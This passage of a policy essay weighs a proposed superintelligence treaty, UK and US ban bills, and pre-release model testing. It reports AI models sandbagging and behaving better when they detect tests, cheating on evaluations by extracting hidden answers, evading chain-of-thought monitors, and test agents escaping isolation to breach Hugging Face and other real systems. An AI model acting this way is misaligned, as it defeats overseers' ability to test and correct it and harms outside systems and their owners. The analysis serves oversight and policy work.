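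The restrictions on research in Article VIII are the most unusual part of the draft, and they follow from the same threefold yearly improvement. After a little more than four years at that rate, developers would need a hundredth of the compute for the same result. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22, which 16 unregistered chips can perform in a week. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to the point of inspecting home computers. A single invention could also cause this problem sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the required compute by a factor of about seven.

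The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Fairly few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

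### Who would run it, and who could stay out

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty under Article III. The Council would act only by consensus, so each government would have a veto. A director-general under the Council would run the technical body and could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

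Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. Under the draft, China and the United States would also run their own verification, and each would probably treat a veto by the other as a sign of guilt. Other members would have little recourse against either country.

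The drafters modeled their treaty mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their preamble, like the NPT's, combines a warning about the danger with a promise to share the technology's peaceful benefits. Members accept inspections and in return keep access to AI chips, much as states without nuclear weapons accept inspectors in return for civilian nuclear technology. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, isn't a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits inspectors. The drafters borrow this arrangement for their own treaty.

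The draft treaty's biggest departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is that no state may have superintelligence. The NPT lets five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, and it has survived four failures to stop proliferation, in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence treaty could not survive one such failure, so members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in states outside the treaty. The draft also adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, which the NPT lacks. However, it too treats states unequally, since a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in France would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors.

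States outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could still rent monitored chips in member states. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

Withdrawal is a danger because a state could build up its chip industry as a member and then leave. Any party to the NPT may withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Article VI of the draft is meant to limit what a departing state could take with it. The Council could cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, and both founding members would have to approve any transfer of chipmaking machines after considering whether the buyer might withdraw. A state that left would also lose its supply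 of new chips. These measures would work much better against a middle-sized country than against the United States or China, which could leave with the largest stocks of chips and the most experienced researchers. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues reject this because the world would lose the use of existing AI.

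### When the prohibition would end

The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people soon signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Statement is a single sentence, which made it easy for people who agree on little else to sign, but it doesn't say who would measure the consensus or how broad it must be.

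Scher and colleagues ask for more scientific evidence. They suggest waiting until researchers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They expect this could take decades. They don't include public support among their conditions. In effect, the American and Chinese governments would decide, and either could keep the treaty's restrictions in place by refusing to agree. The Statement would give the public a say even if the scientists were satisfied, which seems right for a decision that could put most people out of work even if it killed nobody.

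In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, proposes that countries ban superintelligence at home, sign bilateral agreements with one another, and deter everyone else from building it. He rejects a global regulator. In an essay for Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that such a ban could be monitored because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and satellites can detect large data centres. He warned that monitoring could stop being possible within a few years, as algorithms and chips improve.

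A coalition of this kind could start with two or three willing governments, without waiting for a new international organisation. But it leaves China's position unclear. Scher and colleagues give China half the control of their treaty because they think no agreement would work without it. Miotti would rely more on Western control of the chip supply, which gives China less reason to consent and more reason to build its own chips.

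Miotti also dismisses the AI companies' recent calls for a slower pace, which he says would only delay the danger. He says his ban would leave other AI development alone, including AI for defence. But nobody can yet identify the last safe step before superintelligence, so a ban that takes effect in time has to stop some systems that fall well short of it, as the bill ControlAI wrote for the British Parliament would.

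### The British and American bills

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill is based on a draft by ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which also restricts three kinds of "precursor". The first is resources, mainly compute, whose suppliers would have to keep records of their customers. The second is the ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology with little human direction. The third is automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself.

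An individual who broke the main prohibition could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and would normally order the model destroyed. Prosecutors would have to show recklessness, not an intent to build a superintelligence. The draft also presumes a substantial risk if a developer's work has materially improved one of the four skills. A company that trained a model like Claude Mythos Preview in London would therefore begin its defence in a weak position.

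The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was scheduled for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to make little progress after that.

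Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or release one that was not already public. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw.

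The ban also covers systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, which HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and improving themselves. A company that broke the law could lose its assets and be dissolved. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill also tells the government to seek international agreements on AI safety standards. Until it reached such agreements, the United States would be pausing alone, with a lead that Scher and colleagues estimated at six months.

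Both versions of the bill are still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. But Trump could veto the bill, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Based on the election results that Lau and colleagues report, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted for it.

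Congress also has less drastic options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Members worried about AI can support one of these bills without voting to prohibit anything permanently.

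### Whether the law can define superintelligence

These bans define superintelligence differently. Scher and colleagues define it as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The British bill refers to a system that can seriously damage national security by subverting or neutralising the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The American bill covers any AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity.

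Some of these definitions may cover systems that already exist. In his Persuasion essay, Miotti quotes the head of the NSA as confirming that Claude Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, a similar model used against British intelligence might well meet the British definition, although it would be far from superintelligent. The draft treaty's definition is narrow enough to avoid this problem, but no court could establish in advance that a system was able to destroy humanity.

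The reply is that a law can prohibit something measurable instead. A drink-driving law sets a limit for blood alcohol, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a particular driver would have crashed. Article II of the draft treaty similarly treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This answers the objection as a point of law, but it also means the treaty bans many systems that aren't superintelligent, probably including the useful one Dean Ball described in his debate with Max Tegmark.

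### The benefits forgone

The benefits lost to a ban would depend mostly on how long it lasted. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, so progress in medicine would not stop. But they would lose whatever more capable general systems could have added, which might be enormous.

Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. If a halt removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as 27 years of delay would lose. On these assumptions, a five-year halt would clearly be worthwhile, but a fifty-year halt would lose more lives than it saved.

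Several of the assumptions are debatable. A halt might remove only part of the risk, which would shorten the worthwhile delay. Other corrections would lengthen it, because even without a halt, superintelligence would probably not arrive immediately or save half of the people who would otherwise die. The calculation also leaves out people who would never be born after an extinction, and counting them could justify a very long halt. Still, even supporters of prohibition have good reason to want it to end as soon as the problem is solved, and a treaty that can end only if two rival governments agree is badly designed for that.

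### Whether a ban would stop safety research

Opponents say researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without building it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would still leave researchers plenty to study, because 50 to 100 models trained before mid-2025 exceed its limit for new training, and it allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Researchers still understand very little about how these models work, so they could make progress for years without larger ones.

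The objection has more force later on. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, work on today's models would not reveal all the problems, and the scientific consensus that is supposed to end the ban might never form. Building a stronger system to find out would take the risk the treaty is meant to prevent. The internationally monitored project that the drafters suggest would offer a way to end the ban, but it would eventually have to take the same risk, though with more care and less competition.

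Many researchers hope to use AI itself to do alignment research, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to be given it. This is a reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't justify a ban. ControlAI's British draft comes close to one, because its definition of automated AI research includes letting a system choose its own methods for evaluating other AI systems. Researchers could avoid the offence by having a person approve each important stage in advance. Those who didn't could face life imprisonment, even if their only aim was safety.

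### Intrusive powers

A ban would need more power over private citizens than any product regulator has. Governments would track researchers' jobs and make it illegal to publish certain ideas about algorithms. The American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Under ControlAI's draft, British inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system while its owner was forbidden to watch. A minister could order a company to stop work for six months even if it had broken no law. The minister could then renew the order by giving Parliament reasons, without needing its consent.

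Some of the treaty's measures are less alarming than they sound. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rules would mostly affect companies. Restricting the work of several thousand researchers would also spare everyone else from having their computers inspected.

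Scher and colleagues' main reply is that superintelligence itself threatens freedom more. If a company built one that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could control it, but the two can be combined, since a superintelligence might kill everyone if it couldn't be controlled and make somebody a dictator if it could. A person who takes either possibility seriously can reasonably accept inspectors in data centres. A ban on publishing research is harder to accept, because it could last for decades and only officials would know what they had suppressed. A treaty could at least require independent judges to review each prohibition on research, which would lapse unless they agreed that the danger remained.

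## Whether tests before release would find the danger

Approving AI models has a large advantage over a treaty only if the regulator's tests can separate dangerous models from safe ones. The regulator can then stop the dangerous models and let everyone use the rest. People who trust the tests therefore tend to favour product rules, while people who doubt them tend to favour limits on what anyone may build.

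How good the tests need to be depends on the danger. Suppose companies submit 20 frontier models a year, one in 20 is dangerous, and the tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models. The regulator would then approve a dangerous model about once every ten years. That would be a decent record if the model caused a wave of fraud, but a terrible one if it led to losing control of a superintelligence. Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that regulators had established ways to measure such harms, and the evidence since then mostly supports them.

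Approval at release also does nothing about harm that a model causes earlier. In 2026 this stopped being a theoretical objection.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a relevant experiment. They tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to stop taking "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They taught the models written rules against deception, then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

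But in their written reasoning, the models often remarked that the situation looked like a test, and they did so more often after the training. The researchers then altered the reasoning to see whether this mattered. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests, and the researchers said they couldn't rule this out.

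In the same research, the o3 model hid an ability. It came across a document stating that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% on a set of chemistry questions, and it deliberately got some of them wrong. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to design a device that recognised an emissions test.

### The attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

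Capability tests can also fail in more obvious ways. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

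| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest of three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three robust. If a law had imposed stricter duties at 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether they applied to the model.

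The usual rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do, but less sense for a regulator worried about hacking, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test has shown some skill at hacking.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but it rested on much weaker evidence than the FDA demands for a drug.

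METR was also somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was. If OpenAI could catch a model cheating and concealing it, the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Testers who see a model only shortly before its release can't tell whether it has, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

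### Better scores and less readable reasoning

Ten weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with far fewer visible bad tendencies. Before the release, OpenAI built a new test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

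The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Such models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a second AI system can read it for signs of trouble. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It stresses that most of these findings come from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring.

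The simplest explanation for Astra's perfect score is that OpenAI trained the model against this kind of behaviour and the training worked. Astra may instead recognise this kind of test. Reading the model's reasoning is one of the few ways to tell which is right, but it has become less reliable as the scores have improved.

This could get worse for reasons unrelated to any one model's training. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model do more of its computation before it produces any text. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would be an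 unusually valuable product rule because a regulator could reject a model for being impossible to monitor, without having to show that it was dangerous.

### Why a clean result proves less

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, which showed that its safeguards didn't always work. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have asked badly, given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or tested a model that was holding back. The long testing of Fable 5, for example, missed the gap that Amazon's researchers found within days.

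Statistics also limit what testing can show. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure in about one in 330 uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests, even assuming that the tests resemble real use and the model can't tell the two apart.

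Testers can argue more convincingly that a model is harmless if it is plainly too weak to do the harm. A model that can't plan an hour's work couldn't take over a data centre even if it tried. METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities because it thinks limited capability is still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and it can't be made for superintelligence, which is highly capable by definition. A regulator would have to establish that the system *wouldn't* cause a catastrophe, rather than that it couldn't. That would require behavioural tests, which are the tests a capable model is best able to fool.

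### Harm done during tests

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a test OpenAI was running to measure its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company started training several research models it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were mostly supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some found ways around both restrictions. An internal team noticed part of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

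In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed its tests before the people in charge of the repair understood what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, largely to try to cheat on the test. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July.

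A check at release would have come too late because the model mainly responsible was never going on sale and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR's testers had reported in June that Sol cheated unusually often, but they had no way to tell that similar behaviour would lead to an attack on another company two weeks later.

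The monitoring and other safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products weren't running during these tests. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, which is to learn what the underlying model can do. But removing them makes testing for dangerous abilities one of the riskier uses of a model, so a law that required more such tests without saying how to contain them could do harm.

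OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test environment. Code that one model published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

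Three models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description fits a model that believed what it had been told, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. The incidents also complicate the worry about models recognising tests, because these models mistook real computers for part of an exercise.

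Anthropic's figures show how easily testers can miss a rare behaviour. The models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If the breaches had been spread evenly, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. But four of the six came from a single scenario, so a tester who happened to choose it could have found the problem quickly, while one who ran thousands of others might have missed it.

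Training can be dangerous too. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The 30-day government review in Trump's June order would have prevented none of these incidents, because it is voluntary and happens after a company has trained the model and probably used it.

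### Permits to train and to use a model internally

Supporters of product regulation reply that it can start well before a sale. A drug company needs permission to give a new compound to its first volunteer. Under the traditional American procedure for nuclear power, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and a separate operating licence to load the fuel. The regulator examines the site and a preliminary safety analysis at the first stage and the final design at the second. The company can find out that its plan is unacceptable before there is anything radioactive on the site.

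An AI regulator could issue permits for training, for dangerous tests and for internal use. The training permit below follows *Certified Safe* fairly closely, and most of the other conditions are responses to what went wrong in 2026.

| Permit | What the company would have to show | Conditions while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| To train a model | A forecast of its abilities; secure weights; isolation that outsiders have tried to break | Tests of saved copies at agreed points; monitoring of every agent that can use tools; a pause if abilities exceed the forecast |
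| To test it without safeguards | A sealed test site, checked by someone other than its builder; a named person who can stop the test | Live monitoring; a report to the regulator within hours of an escape |
| To use it internally | Test results, including how well the model evades monitors | A list of permitted tasks; human approval before it changes its own monitoring or trains a successor; a new application after a major upgrade |

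Companies already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI tests models like Astra for alignment before using them internally. It also requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A permit would make such rules binding and let an outsider check that the company followed them. An inspector who had seen the alert of 27 June might have stopped the test, but would also have needed to know about the warning in May.

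The main practical difficulty is that a leading company trains many models that never leave the laboratory, and requiring a month's review of each would severely slow research. A regulator could instead license the laboratory and its procedures, and require individual permits only for the largest training runs and the most capable models. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens already work under a similar system of registration and inspection. Exempting smaller runs entirely would be risky, since the model behind the Hugging Face breach was only comparable in scale to Sol.

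A more basic objection is that an early permit moves the test earlier without improving it. The regulator would still rely on uncertain estimates of capability and on reasoning that the model may be able to control. But it would get several chances to notice a problem instead of one, and the earlier chances would come while the model was weaker and a mistake would probably do less harm. This advantage shrinks if AI advances rapidly inside one company, because a model could gain important abilities between checks. The regulator would then have to check every few days or refuse the run at the outset, and refusing all such runs would be close to a national version of the treaty.

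### Who would run the tests

In the United States, CAISI could do some of this work. It became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's September order on terminology. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. In 2024 the most capable models each cost at least ten times CAISSI's budget to train. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the budget at $11 million and shows a request to Congress for $28 million in fiscal year 2027.

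Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the government promised it another £120 million in October. The institute says it employs more than 100 technical staff. The American counterpart, CAISI, has teams that its parent agency, NIST, describes as "small". But by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with fewer safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

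The government hired a director for CAISSI in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the head of the parent agency took over as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told AP in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. More money would be of little use to the public if the centre couldn't publish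 unwelcome results.

The British institute isn't fully independent either. It belongs to the government, its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to work at OpenAI, and it needs companies' cooperation to access unreleased models. Its advantages are mainly money and staff. Britain has also budgeted £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If that unit can obtain companies' records, it could do for AI some of what accident investigators do for aviation.

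CAISSI's official remit is a further limitation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but by the time anyone can demonstrate that a model is willing to deceive its developer, the finding may come too late to be useful.

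Private evaluators know a great deal, but the companies set the terms of their work. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions based on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of them.

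The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the classified tests in Trump's June order, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would add capacity quickly, though so far the proposal covers only models' hacking skills.

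### Findings that would strengthen each side

Blind trials would give the best evidence for relying on tests. One team would train a model to conceal an ability or a goal, and independent testers would try to find out what it was. Anthropic ran a small trial like this in 2025. Three of four teams found the hidden goal, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Regulators would learn much more from trials on models as capable as Astra, with an outside body choosing what to hide. They could then estimate how often their tests miss something, which nobody can do at present.

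Permits for training would also look much more workable if companies trained and tested several more generations of models under the new security rules without another escape, especially if outsiders kept the record of incidents. A fall in recorded misbehaviour would be weaker evidence on its own, since the same fall would occur if a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour.

The case for a prohibition would be much stronger if a released model turned out to have an important ability that it had concealed from every tester. A serious breach at a laboratory that had followed all the isolation and monitoring rules would also strengthen the case, as would a large jump in ability between two checks. If models' reasoning became unreadable and researchers found no substitute for reading it, governments would have more reason to limit the computing power used in training, which they can measure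 without relying on anything the model writes.

These findings would give less support to emergency powers, because an official deciding whether to shut down a model needs to know that it is dangerous and would usually have to learn that from the same tests.

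## Whether regulators would have time to learn from mistakes

Drug and aircraft regulators sometimes approve dangerous products. Their rules have improved largely because people noticed the harm, stopped it and wrote better ones. An AI regulator could rely on the same process only if its first serious failure left people able to respond, and if they responded before much more capable models arrived.

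### What regulators learned from three disasters

| Disaster | Harm | How long the product stayed in use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | About six weeks | A 1938 law, eight months after the first reports, added review before sale |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | About 10,000 babies with severe defects, many of whom died | Four years in West Germany | US amendments in 1962, eleven months after the German withdrawal, required proof of effectiveness and explicit approval |
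| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths in two crashes | Four and a half months after the first crash | A 2020 law, 26 months after the first crash, made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems |

The 1937 recall prevented most of the possible harm. Inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir, so roughly six gallons caused all the deaths. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, which helps explain why it could pass one so quickly.

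Thalidomide's harm took longer to detect because it appeared months after the dose, in the patient's child. The 1962 amendments also ended a rule that had nearly let the drug into the United States. Under that rule, a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, so Frances Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal has a similar default for late evaluations.

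The US aviation regulator, the FAA, misjudged its first warning about the Boeing 737 MAX. After a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to handle the fault and left the aircraft in service. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and many others had done so. It stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing rewrote software that had relied on a single sensor.

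In each case investigators could trace the harm to a product, and officials could then collect it or ground it. Even the slowest response came while nearly everyone at risk was still unharmed.

### Why the first failure might be the last

Superintelligence could break this pattern. If people lost control of a system that could outplan them and copy itself, inspectors couldn't collect the copies, and there might be no way to fix the mistake or apply the lesson to a later model. In his June essay, Amodei mentions a milder version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

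Smaller accidents could provide some practice, and there have been several in 2026. But the accidents people recover from tend to involve systems too weak to prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI can test its new safeguards against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July, but not yet against a system that would give no sign of trouble until nobody could stop it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but people would survive it and presumably regulate AI afterwards.

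Much therefore depends on how much time separates the two kinds of failure. If a system that can wreck the internet arrives several model generations before one that nobody can stop, regulators may get a warning comparable to the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. If AI is rapidly improving itself by then, the gap could be a few months, which is less time than Congress needed to act in 1938.

Amodei's June plan for an aviation-style regulator depends on noticing when AI systems become dangerous enough to need harsher rules. He accepted that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials." He thought it too early to adopt the harsher rules, but he wanted governments to prepare to act faster.

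### The chance of missing one dangerous model

Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies submit 20 frontier models a year and 1% of them could cause irreversible harm. If tests catch 90% of these dangerous models, the chance that a model is both dangerous and approved is 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000. The chance of approving at least one dangerous model in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Over five years and 100 models, it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

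| Share of dangerous models that tests catch | Chance of missing at least one in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 90% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

A regulator with 90% tests would make this mistake about once in 50 years on average, which would be an excellent record for most products. But the risk of making it within five years is close to the 10% chance of extinction at which Scher and colleagues, who drafted the superintelligence treaty, would halt development.

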